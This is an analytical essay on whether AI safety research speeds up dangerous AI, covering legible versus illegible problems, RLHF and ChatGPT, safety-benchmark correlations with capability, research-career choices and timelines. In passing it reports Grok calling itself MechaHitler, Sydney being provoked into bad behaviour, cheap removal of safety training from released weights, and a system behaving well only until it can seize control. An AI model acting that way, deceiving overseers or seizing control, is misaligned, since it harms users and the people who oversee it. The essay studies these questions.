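But the threshold applied to particular dangers, and deployment happened in stages, with cyber defence partners getting access before June. Amodei also thought that the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Another company might not have accepted that loss, and Amodei was defending Anthropic's record when he described it. Microsoft's release of Sydney fits the trade-off model better, because the company deployed a system with obvious faults that it could have reduced. Both models may be right for different risks, if companies apply something close to a fixed threshold to dangers that frighten their leaders and make trade-offs on the rest.

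### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai's argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) depends on this difference between dangers that would make leaders delay deployment and dangers that wouldn't. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, such as a model helping terrorists make bioweapons. They are then unlikely to deploy AI, or allow others to, while the problem appears unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy AI without solving them. Dai was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems, since people who cannot see a problem will probably dismiss it. A follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025), described many of them as philosophical and mentioned the question of whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy.

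The argument has three premises:

1. Leaders wait for solutions to legible problems before they deploy very powerful AI.
2. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, which are still dangerous.

Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. It is also better than working on the solution directly, because developers are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they do not see.

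Work on a problem can therefore go from reducing risk to increasing it when the problem becomes legible. Suppose an obscure flaw adds 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction if developers leave it in place. A researcher who solves it while it is still obscure has perhaps a 10% chance of getting the solution adopted, so the work reduces the risk by an expected 0.2 points. Somebody else then explains the flaw to company leaders, who decide not to deploy until it is solved. Solving it a year sooner now means deploying a year sooner, and if other obscure flaws remain, the same work might increase the risk by 1 point. Dai advises organisations to watch for this and change direction, even though their staff and funding will create pressure to continue.

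#### Do leaders wait?

Many of the replies to Dai disputed the first premise. One commenter called it "the halt assumption" and pointed to xAI, whose chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler about a week before the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another observed that software firms have rushed out releases since they moved from selling discs to running programs on servers, because they can fix faults later. A third expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

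If leaders go ahead anyway, work on legible problems is valuable. In the example, let p be the probability that leaders would wait for a solution to the flaw once they understood it. Solving the flaw sooner adds 1 point of risk if they would wait and removes 2 points if they would not. The expected reduction in risk is 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points, so the work does harm in expectation only if p is above two-thirds.

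The Grok case is weak evidence about p for the most dangerous systems because, as another commenter replied, current releases were not that dangerous, and leaders may be more careful when the stakes are higher. The Mythos release suggests that some leaders are more careful then. Dai responded by restricting the argument to problems that are likely to hold up deployment. This makes the first premise true by definition, but a researcher now has to find out which problems those are, and it isn't enough that a problem is easy to understand.

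#### Does solving the problem bring deployment forward?

Dai had felt uneasy to hear that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter thought the argument gave the wrong answer in this case. Carlsmith was to work on the model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave, and the commenter thought a poor spec was extremely unlikely to make Anthropic slow down. Without Carlsmith, the commenter argued, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with a worse spec. Another commenter noted that work on a legible problem can also show how far away a solution is. If researchers keep finding ways round every defence against misuse, their results may support a more cautious policy.

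John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, distrusted the form of the argument, which tells people not to make a straightforward improvement because others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing. He also objected that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, with RLHF as the main example.

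#### Is time all that the illegible problems need?

Legibility comes in degrees and varies with the audience. A problem that is obvious to safety researchers may be obscure to a minister. Trying to solve a half-understood problem can be a good way of explaining it, and problems also become clearer as AI improves. One commenter thought the best time to work on a danger is when it has just become legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in a model and test remedies. Another pointed to a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who asked what technical work done now would improve a company's plans once the company was close to deploying a transformative system. The commenter took him to be looking for problems that companies did not yet see but would see by then, so that solutions would be ready.

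Some obscure problems may not be solvable until clearer ones are solved. In a version of this reply that Dai attributes to Christiano, researchers who want to align systems much stronger than today's may first need to learn to align current models. Dai would ask whether some more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

People might also be able to postpone the philosophical problems until after they have built very powerful AI, provided they can still correct it. An early mistake about ethics would then not be permanent. But somebody would have to decide when and how to correct the system, and the commenter who suggested postponement admitted that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones.

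Arguments like Dai's may themselves do harm. One commenter complained that fear of advancing capabilities "terrifies people out of thinking about AI alignment in novel concrete ways". People who avoid practical work for this reason may never learn which of their ideas could be built, and so may miss progress on the illegible problems too. Another commenter replied that dangerous capabilities had probably advanced more than opportunities had been missed, but conceded that this would be hard to study without bias.

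The argument is most convincing when a company has publicly made a safeguard a condition of release, as with the cyber protections for Mythos. Even then, leaving the problem unsolved gains limited time. According to Constantin, Anthropic was saying by October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Dai's follow-up suggests persuading decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see, so that they do not treat a list of solved problems as proof of safety. That suggestion is useful even if the argument fails in most cases.

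### Alignment with a bad principal

In all these cases, the people who control the AI want it to be safe. Guest and colleagues use the term "bad principal problem" for cases in which the principal, the person or institution whose wishes the system follows, wants to do harm. A totalitarian government could use well-aligned AI for mass surveillance to stay in power. Its ruler might hesitate to put an unpredictable system in charge of the secret police, but alignment makes a system more useful and less likely to cause an accident that would hurt the government itself.

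Better alignment can reduce or increase misuse, depending on whether the principal or somebody else intends it. If a customer asks a company's chatbot for help with a bioweapon and the company does not want to help, better alignment with the company makes a refusal more likely. But it also makes the chatbot more likely to help if the company's leaders want the weapon. Aligning systems with their users instead brings the danger that Critch saw in giving everyone a more powerful agent. Krueger compares it to everybody waking up a thousand times smarter, when many people would start exploiting weaknesses in laws and customs. Alignment with the developer avoids this danger but could concentrate extreme power in one company.

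Developers also lose sole control of a model once others have its weights, the numbers that training produces. Guest and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers largely removed a language model's safety training for a few hundred dollars, on consumer-grade computers. They recommend protecting the weights of the most powerful models and offering access through a website or similar service, where the developer can still block some uses. They also recommend that governments restrict malicious groups' access to the computing power needed to train such models.

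The harm to existential safety depends on what the bad principal would do with a less aligned system. A dictator who would use it anyway might lose control of it, which could be even worse than a dictator controlling an aligned system, since most dictators want at least some people to survive. In that case, alignment could lower the risk of extinction while making the dictatorship more secure. If the dictator would have waited for a reliable system, alignment research is part of the reason the dictator has one.

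### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. We can use it to compare these benefits and harms by asking how a piece of research changes the order in which technologies arrive. Safety research can change that order for better or worse.

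Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for research funders and regulators. Their model is low-emission energy, a substitute technology that provides a similar benefit to fossil fuels with less risk and can prevent some of their damage if it arrives early. They also recommend advancing defensive and safety technologies. In AI, a program that repairs software flaws before hackers find them would be defensive, while a filter that stops a model from helping hackers would be a safety technology. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), changed the name but kept the approach.

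Suppose a dangerous kind of AI will become available in year 8 and adequate protection against it in year 10, leaving people exposed for two years. These hypothetical projects would change the dates as follows.

| Project | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 8 | Year 10 | 2 |
| A | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 |
| B | Year 8 | Year 9 | 1 |
| C | Year 6 | Year 9 | 3 |

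Project C is harmful because it speeds up protection by one year but the danger by two, which lengthens the exposure by a year. Projects A and B shorten the exposure equally, although A contributes far more to protection. B is probably the better choice, because A leaves two fewer years to prepare for any other dangers from the same AI.

Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. In AI safety, protective and risky technologies are often hard to separate, because the method that protects people from a system may also make the system worth deploying. A researcher who wants to apply the approach has to predict who will use a result and what they will build next, the kind of forecast that Steiner's game requires.

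Individual researchers also have little control over timing beyond choosing what to work on and whether to publish it. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes share a dual-use finding only with people who are building safeguards, although this makes the work harder for others to check. Steiner is more sceptical of secrecy, because hoarded results lose their value quickly. Steiner mostly advises against doing research whose results would be harmful in other people's hands, and advises withholding such results mainly when they are unexpected.

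## Evidence on whether safety research speeds up AI

RLHF, which trains models on people's judgements, is the main historical case because safety researchers helped develop it and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT. TIME describes Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI in 2017, as one of the method's principal architects. His colleagues finished their first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and others at OpenAI later turned the method into products. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

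### What RLHF did for ChatGPT

Christiano defended the work on RLHF in early 2023. In the comments, one reader credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because it seemed to be almost the only difference from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant anyone could easily use, whereas OpenAI had built the earlier versions for developers. OpenAI had also released a model tuned without RLHF and a successor tuned with it, and the side-by-side comparisons Christiano had seen showed a real but modest gain. He thought ChatGPT would have attracted about as much attention if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead of using RLHF.

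Microsoft's Sydney chatbot then offered a comparison, but too many things differed between the two chatbots to settle how much RLHF contributed. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and the commenter considered it too badly behaved to be a viable product. Perhaps RLHF does little for the average answer but prevents many of the terrible ones, which matter most to a company worried about its reputation. But Sydney could also search the web, and users exploited this to provoke it. Another commenter thought the problem was bad training rather than the lack of RLHF, because older models without RLHF repeated themselves less.

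### Christiano's defence

Christiano had always expected RLHF to fail in some cases. People cannot always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well only until it can seize control. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge. Like RLHF, these remedies train models on expensive human judgements, and most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought this was impractical. A working version of RLHF would show that such training was practical, and would let people study the method's failures instead of arguing about them.

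Christiano conceded that the follow-up methods had gone less well than he hoped. Most did not work well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected interesting results from much smaller models and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have let somebody else develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suit small models. Christiano found this the most convincing argument that the RLHF work had not had much impact.

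He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that the acceleration was small. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He guessed that this work might have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

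A critic objected that if others would have done the work anyway, it did no good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that most science and engineering has its effect this way. But an early start matters for the harm too, so the defence works only if it helped the harder alignment research more than it helped companies build dangerous systems.

### How many weeks?

The commenter who gave RLHF so much credit estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by $10 billion. Christiano thought this was far too high until he learned that the estimate covered all AI investment, which the commenter put at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. On those figures, the increase was 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size in total investment would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

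A simple model shows what this estimate depends on. Suppose advanced AI arrives when investment and other inputs, such as researchers' skill, have grown enough. Investment would have grown by a fraction g each year, and it permanently rises by an extra fraction x. If growing investment accounts for a share s of progress, the arrival date moves forward by

s × ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g) years

The growth rates and shares in the table are invented.

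| Yearly growth in investment | Share of progress due to investment | Effect of 2% more | Effect of 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 100% | Half | 0.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 25% | All | 4.6 weeks | 11.4 weeks |

The second row is close to Christiano's guess. The third is several times higher because investment that grows slowly takes longer to rise by 5%. A rise that lasts only one year matters much less. An extra 5% of a year's spending equals 2.6 weeks of spending at the time, but if spending doubles every year, three years later companies will spend the same sum in about two days.

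Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole sped up AI by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The commenter gave the new investment three to five times the usual weight because they thought it was aimed more directly at advanced AI than most investment. ChatGPT might also have started a race between Google and Microsoft that would attract still more money. Christiano thought people would soon have noticed how good language models had become anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. In that case, ChatGPT mostly caused investment to happen earlier.

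All these figures are guesses about ChatGPT's effect, and RLHF is responsible for only part of that effect. The commenter attributed at least half of it to RLHF, while Christiano's view of ChatGPT implies a much smaller share.

### If others would have done it anyway

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputed the claim that someone else would soon have done the same work. Conjecture argued that few researchers were working at the cutting edge, and that before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure, so an obvious idea could go unused for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. AI companies then started training models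 to do it, which made the models significantly more capable.

Conjecture also argued that small early gains compound, which is partly right. If progress is exponential, a 1% gain today is still a 1% gain in ten years, when 1% is a much larger amount. But progress that is a week ahead now will still be only a week ahead later. This lead grows only if the early gain also makes later progress faster, for example by attracting investors. Early work can still matter more, because a gain of a given size is a larger proportion of what exists at the time.

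Conjecture's other objection is that if every alignment researcher reasoned like Christiano, their small accelerations would add up. If a hundred researchers each bring dangerous AI forward by four days, and their contributions are separate, together they bring it forward by more than a year. The argument that someone else would have done the work anyway can also mislead them. Suppose ten safety researchers could each develop a method, and nobody else is close. Each can truthfully say that the method would have been developed without them, but if all ten had declined, nobody would have developed it for years. The argument excuses the whole group only if someone outside it would have done the work.

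Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. The commenter disagreed, saying that Schulman was also partly motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. A company focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT would have been much better evidence for Christiano's view, but the commenter knew of none except Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI.

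People can earn money and prestige by advancing AI capabilities, so Conjecture expected them to find reasons for doing so too easily. It wanted an "overwhelming" case before anyone advances AI for the sake of alignment. These incentives justify some extra suspicion, but a standard that high would also rule out work with a large expected benefit and a small, uncertain harm.

### A test for individual projects

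Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to check for capabilities externalities without reconstructing history. They suggested measuring how much a method improves both a safety goal and general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy or video game scores. A method passes if it improves safety relative to general capabilities. They advised cautious researchers to prefer methods that leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

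Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike those it has seen before. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this too. If each extra point of accuracy normally brings 0.8 points of anomaly detection, a method that adds 5 points of accuracy and 4 of detection makes the system no safer than ordinary progress would. Adding the same 4 points of detection without any accuracy would improve safety relative to general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted real models in this way and found that some methods do improve detection without improving accuracy.

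Hendrycks and Mazeika were wary of training on what users prefer, as RLHF does, because users prefer smarter models. They suggested modelling more lasting values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. They also said that researchers who want truthful models should work on honesty or calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and leave plain accuracy to others. Some safety researchers say they must advance capabilities to study later dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that the rest of the field would do that for them, and that there were plenty of neglected problems to work on in the meantime. They drew the opposite conclusion from Christiano, who had excused capabilities work on the grounds that others would do it anyway.

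The test is useful because a research group can run it on its own results before publication, but it could miss much of what people blame RLHF for. Christiano thought RLHF sped up AI mainly by making models more useful and profitable, and that it did not seem to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk. A method could make an unsellable model popular without changing any of its exam scores.

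### "Safetywashing"

Two years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and a larger team applied the same idea to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether scores on safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable. If they do, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety.

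The team first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to weight the tests so that the models' weighted totals differed as much as possible. This total, which they used as the capability score, accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 4.58, and a Qwen model with half a billion scored −7.56.

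Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark, scoring each benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They called correlations below 40% low. The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

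| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people are likely to prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
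| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. The correlation could also depend on how researchers measured a property. For calibration, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but root mean squared calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks when a model is very accurate, so an accurate model does well on it even if its confidence is somewhat off.

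#### Why correlation does not settle the matter

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability does not mean that work on that kind of safety makes AI more capable. Taller children know more words because they are older, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller. Training with more computing power could likewise raise both scores without either causing the other. Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores had an 83.1% correlation with computing power, slightly higher than their correlation with capability. A method could still reduce a model's misconceptions without affecting its mathematical ability or medical knowledge.

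A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a project won't speed up AI either. Resistance to jailbreaks showed no positive link with capability, but a company that had been holding back a model for fear of misuse might release it sooner with a better defence. To find out whether a project raises capability, researchers have to train the same model with and without the new method and compare the results, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. Even the Brier score may work well in this comparison, because the model's accuracy can stay the same. Ren and colleagues still prefer benchmarks designed to control for capability, because researchers tend to ignore rules about how to use a benchmark once it becomes popular.

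The correlations are more useful for judging whether a problem needs extra researchers. If scaling up models already reduces misconceptions, a safety researcher may do more good by working on sycophancy, which gets worse with scale. But this assumes that the benchmark measures the danger people care about, and a model that knows everyday moral norms, for example, may still not follow them.

### Later benchmark studies

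Safety benchmarks that correlate weakly with capability don't all measure one common quality called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data to compare these benchmarks and found that many had very low correlations with each other. The three jailbreak benchmarks were the clear exception. A model can therefore be good at refusing jailbreaks and poor at calibration.

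In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 with usable results. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked the models quite differently. Some benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024.

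In one question from BBQ, a popular bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ matched reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests, and that the way researchers score a test can matter more than its subject. Results tended to agree across benchmarks on which a language model grades free answers, even when the benchmarks tested different things. Some of the apparent links between safety and capability may therefore come from the format of the tests.

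*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and says whether each was safe. Models' ability to judge both safe and unsafe records correctly had a correlation of 0.71 with their general knowledge. For safe records alone, the correlation was only 0.16, down from 0.85 when the study had covered just nine models.

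They were similarly surprised when they compared R-Judge with AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. A correlation of −0.64 across seven models suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are a better sample than seven, but many belong to the same few families, and moderate correlations like the 33% for Discrim-Eval could easily change with a different selection of models.

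### Has interpretability improved models?

Critch expected companies to find interpretability useful in product development. Critics of the field often say almost the opposite, that it produces few insights anyone can act on. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined this criticism for natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They built a citation network of more than 185,000 papers around two leading conferences from 2018 to 2023, surveyed 138 people in the field and read 556 papers.

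Other researchers cited interpretability work often, built on its findings and used its terms. Those who answered the survey also considered it important for progress in the field. This is evidence against the claim that nobody uses the results, as is the paper on longer texts that Guest and colleagues cite, whose authors credited mechanistic interpretability with inspiring it.

But researchers may cite a paper only as a courtesy, and those who say a finding helped them cannot easily know what they would have done without it. Mosbach and colleagues also counted studies of how models behave, a much broader category than studies of their inner workings, and still ended by calling for more useful work. Interpretability has probably contributed ideas to people who build models. It is still unclear whether those ideas made the models better or arrived much sooner than they otherwise would have.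 A stronger test would be to train a model without a design change that developers trace to an interpretability result, and then check how close other groups were to making the same change.

### From earlier AI to existential risk

None of these studies or estimates measures an effect on existential risk. Investment, benchmark scores and citations are only indirectly related to it, and even a reliable figure for the acceleration would not show how much harm a lost week does. If an extra year to prepare for advanced AI lowered the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, an invented figure, the four days in Christiano's estimate would be worth about 0.01 points, and RLHF did good if it lowered the risk by more than that. The commenter's figures, which attribute 12 weeks to ChatGPT and half of those to RLHF, would raise the threshold to about 0.12 points. Nobody has measured the value of the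 extra year or the benefit of RLHF to later alignment research.

Christiano thought the lost time mattered little. If work done in 2018 makes everything happen a week earlier, the lost week comes from around 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risk. He expected most useful safety work to come later, once researchers had systems close enough to the dangerous ones to study their failures. He also thought that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, then catch up in a rush when they realized how capable it was.

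Conjecture did not accept the argument about a later rush. It argued that trying to find everything existing models can do means discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody could say in advance which of those capabilities would be safe in the next model. Chain-of-thought prompting had spread slowly, and Conjecture considered that delay valuable.

The value of a week also depends on what the danger is. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI will give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, whether or not anyone loses control of the AI. If Nielsen is right, much alignment work speeds up the arrival of that power, and the benefit Christiano weighed against the lost days is smaller than he supposed.

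## The value of what the researcher learns

Research that does little for existential safety can still make the researcher more effective in later work. This gain is the educational value of an area, L in the equation for choosing one. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness but 6 for educational value, and gave preference learning 1 and 4. Critch expected the educational value to come mostly from looking for ways to use the area for existential safety.

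### Learning, teaching, credentials and fit

Critch excluded teaching from the score. A lecturer who gives the same game theory course for the tenth year may make thirty students more effective while learning almost nothing.

Credentials and contacts are also separate from what a researcher learns, although career advisers often group them with skills as "career capital", meaning anything that improves a person's position for later work. A doctorate from a famous interpretability group would impress employers even if the graduate had forgotten the methods. Someone who learned the same methods from published papers would have the knowledge but not the contacts. The distinction matters because a fashionable field can offer excellent contacts while teaching a researcher little about extinction.

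People also enter a field to find out whether it suits them, which matters when they finally choose an agenda. A student who spends a summer on agent foundations and finds proofs tedious is no better at research afterwards, but can avoid four years in the wrong field. Unlike a skill, knowledge of personal fit is useful only if it might change the student's plans.

### Why agent foundations scored 8 and accountability 3

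Critch gave agent foundations the highest educational score because he thought it was the most useful area for questioning assumptions that might be wrong. Developers might assume, for example, that an operation is safe to perform a million times because it was safe the first thousand times. Agent foundations helped Critch ask how safe each operation would have to be. Research on robustness helps developers ask whether the thousand trials are still evidence of safety once conditions have changed, and this was his main reason for thinking robustness worth studying.

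Human-robot interaction (7) appealed to Critch for a similar reason. A robot has more possible positions and actions than the person beside it can consciously track, and he expected humanity as a whole to have the same difficulty with AI. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning learn firsthand how hard it is to make several systems behave well together. Interpretability (6) had produced some surprising evidence that a system could be understandable without performing much worse, which changes what the public can reasonably demand.

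Nearly all these reasons are about better judgement rather than technique. They come mostly from Critch's own experience, and somebody who already knew decision theory well would probably learn less from agent foundations than a machine-learning engineer would.

Accountability scored only 3 because its technical side was so undeveloped, though Critch hoped the score would not discourage people from contributing. A lack of progress cannot fully explain the score, since he considered agent foundations even more neglected. But agent foundations can draw on decades of decision theory and game theory, so a newcomer has plenty to read. The 3 seems fair for someone who plans to study accountability from papers. Someone who tried to build an audit for a real AI company might learn a great deal, and Critch's definition includes that kind of learning too.

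### Two years of learning

Learning usually costs time that a researcher could have spent on useful work. Suppose a researcher in a useful area produces 8 units of benefit a year. Moving to a more educational area would yield only 3 units a year for two years, but 12 a year after that. All these numbers are invented. If T is the number of years in which the researcher's work can still make a difference, and T is at least two, the totals are

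Staying: 8T

Learning first: 3 × 2 + 12(T − 2) = 12T − 18

Learning first is better if 12T − 18 is greater than 8T, which is true when T is more than 4.5 years. The researcher produces 10 fewer units during the two years of learning, then 4 extra units a year, so catching up takes another two and a half years. Learning first is ahead by only 2 units if five years are left, and by 22 if ten are left.

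This assumes that the researcher does move on. People who join a field to learn from it make friends there, get promoted and become interested in its problems. Let q be the probability that the researcher stays in the educational area for good, producing 3 units a year. The expected total is then (1 − q)(12T − 18) + 3qT, and learning first wins only if

T > 18(1 − q) / (4 − 9q)

| Chance of never moving on | Years needed for learning first to win |
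|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 5.2 |
| 20% | 6.5 |
| 30% | 9.7 |
| 40% | 27 |

When the chance of not leaving on schedule reaches about 44%, the denominator is zero and no amount of time is enough. A researcher with a 55% chance of leaving on schedule should therefore not go, even though they would probably leave on time.

A beginner gives up less output while learning. If a student would produce 2 units a year without training, and 1 while learning, the break-even point falls to 2.2 years. Advice to stop studying because time is short therefore suits an experienced researcher much better than a student.

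### Exploring, exploiting and the value of information

Statisticians study a related choice through the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler can exploit, by playing the machine with the best record so far, or explore, by trying another to see whether it pays better. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found the best strategy for a version in which later winnings count for less. The gambler gives each machine an index based on its own record and plays the one with the highest index. A machine the gambler has hardly tried gets a higher index than its average payout alone would justify, because it may turn out to be very good and the gambler could then keep playing it. This bonus shrinks as the gambler cares less about the future.

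James March, who studied organisations, applied the same distinction to firms in 1991. He argued that firms tend to explore too little because the returns from exploiting what they already know are quicker and more certain. But a firm that only explores runs many experiments and never gets good at anything, and a researcher who keeps changing fields in order to learn has the same problem.

The value of a single act of exploring can be estimated as the value of the information it provides. This is the expected result of the best choice one could make with the information, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set out the theory in 1966.

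For example, a student expects to produce 8 units a year in interpretability. In agent foundations, the student has a 30% chance of being excellent and producing 14, and a 70% chance of producing 4. The average is 7, so without more information the student should choose interpretability. Suppose a three-month trial would reveal which is true. The student would switch in 30% of cases and otherwise stay, for an average of 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 8 = 9.8 units a year, which is 1.8 more than without the information. If the student produces nothing during the trial, they lose 2 units of interpretability work, so the trial increases their expected total output only if more than about 16 months remain when it starts.

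So short trials can be worthwhile when a two-year course is not. A trial that could not change the student's mind would have no value as information. Real trials also give misleading results, which lowers the figure. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) mainly advises newcomers to do things, ideally with other people, because this changes their views fastest. It adds that a person has to hold views before anything can change them. In the example, a student who had not estimated the 30% and the 14 would not know whether the trial was worth the time.

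### How many years are left?

In late 2026 many people shortened their estimates of T. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

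Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks and models. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

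Forecasters disagree widely about how much time people have. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert. Ege Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

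One person's forecast can also change a lot in a year. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024), Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about three years. By February 2026, Jurkovic's median forecast had moved to the end of 2029. In November, in a later edit to the essay, Jurkovic moved it back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment. A doctoral student who changed plans with each revision would not have finished any project.

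Using a median forecast as T in the two-stage example can give the wrong answer. Suppose a researcher sees a 70% chance that one year remains and a 30% chance that fifteen do. The median is one year, far below the break-even point, so it favors staying. Yet the expected total from staying is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 120 = 41.6 units, and from learning first it is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 162 = 50.7. Learning first has the higher expected total because so much more work fits into fifteen years, even though that future is less likely.

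That calculation counts a unit of benefit equally in both futures. But each useful result may matter more if only a year remains, because few people are ready. In this example, staying is the better choice if a unit is worth more than 3.6 times as much in the short future as in the long one. A researcher who thinks nothing done in a single year would help should plan for the long future. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi thought people working on existential risk already put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

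### When AI does the research

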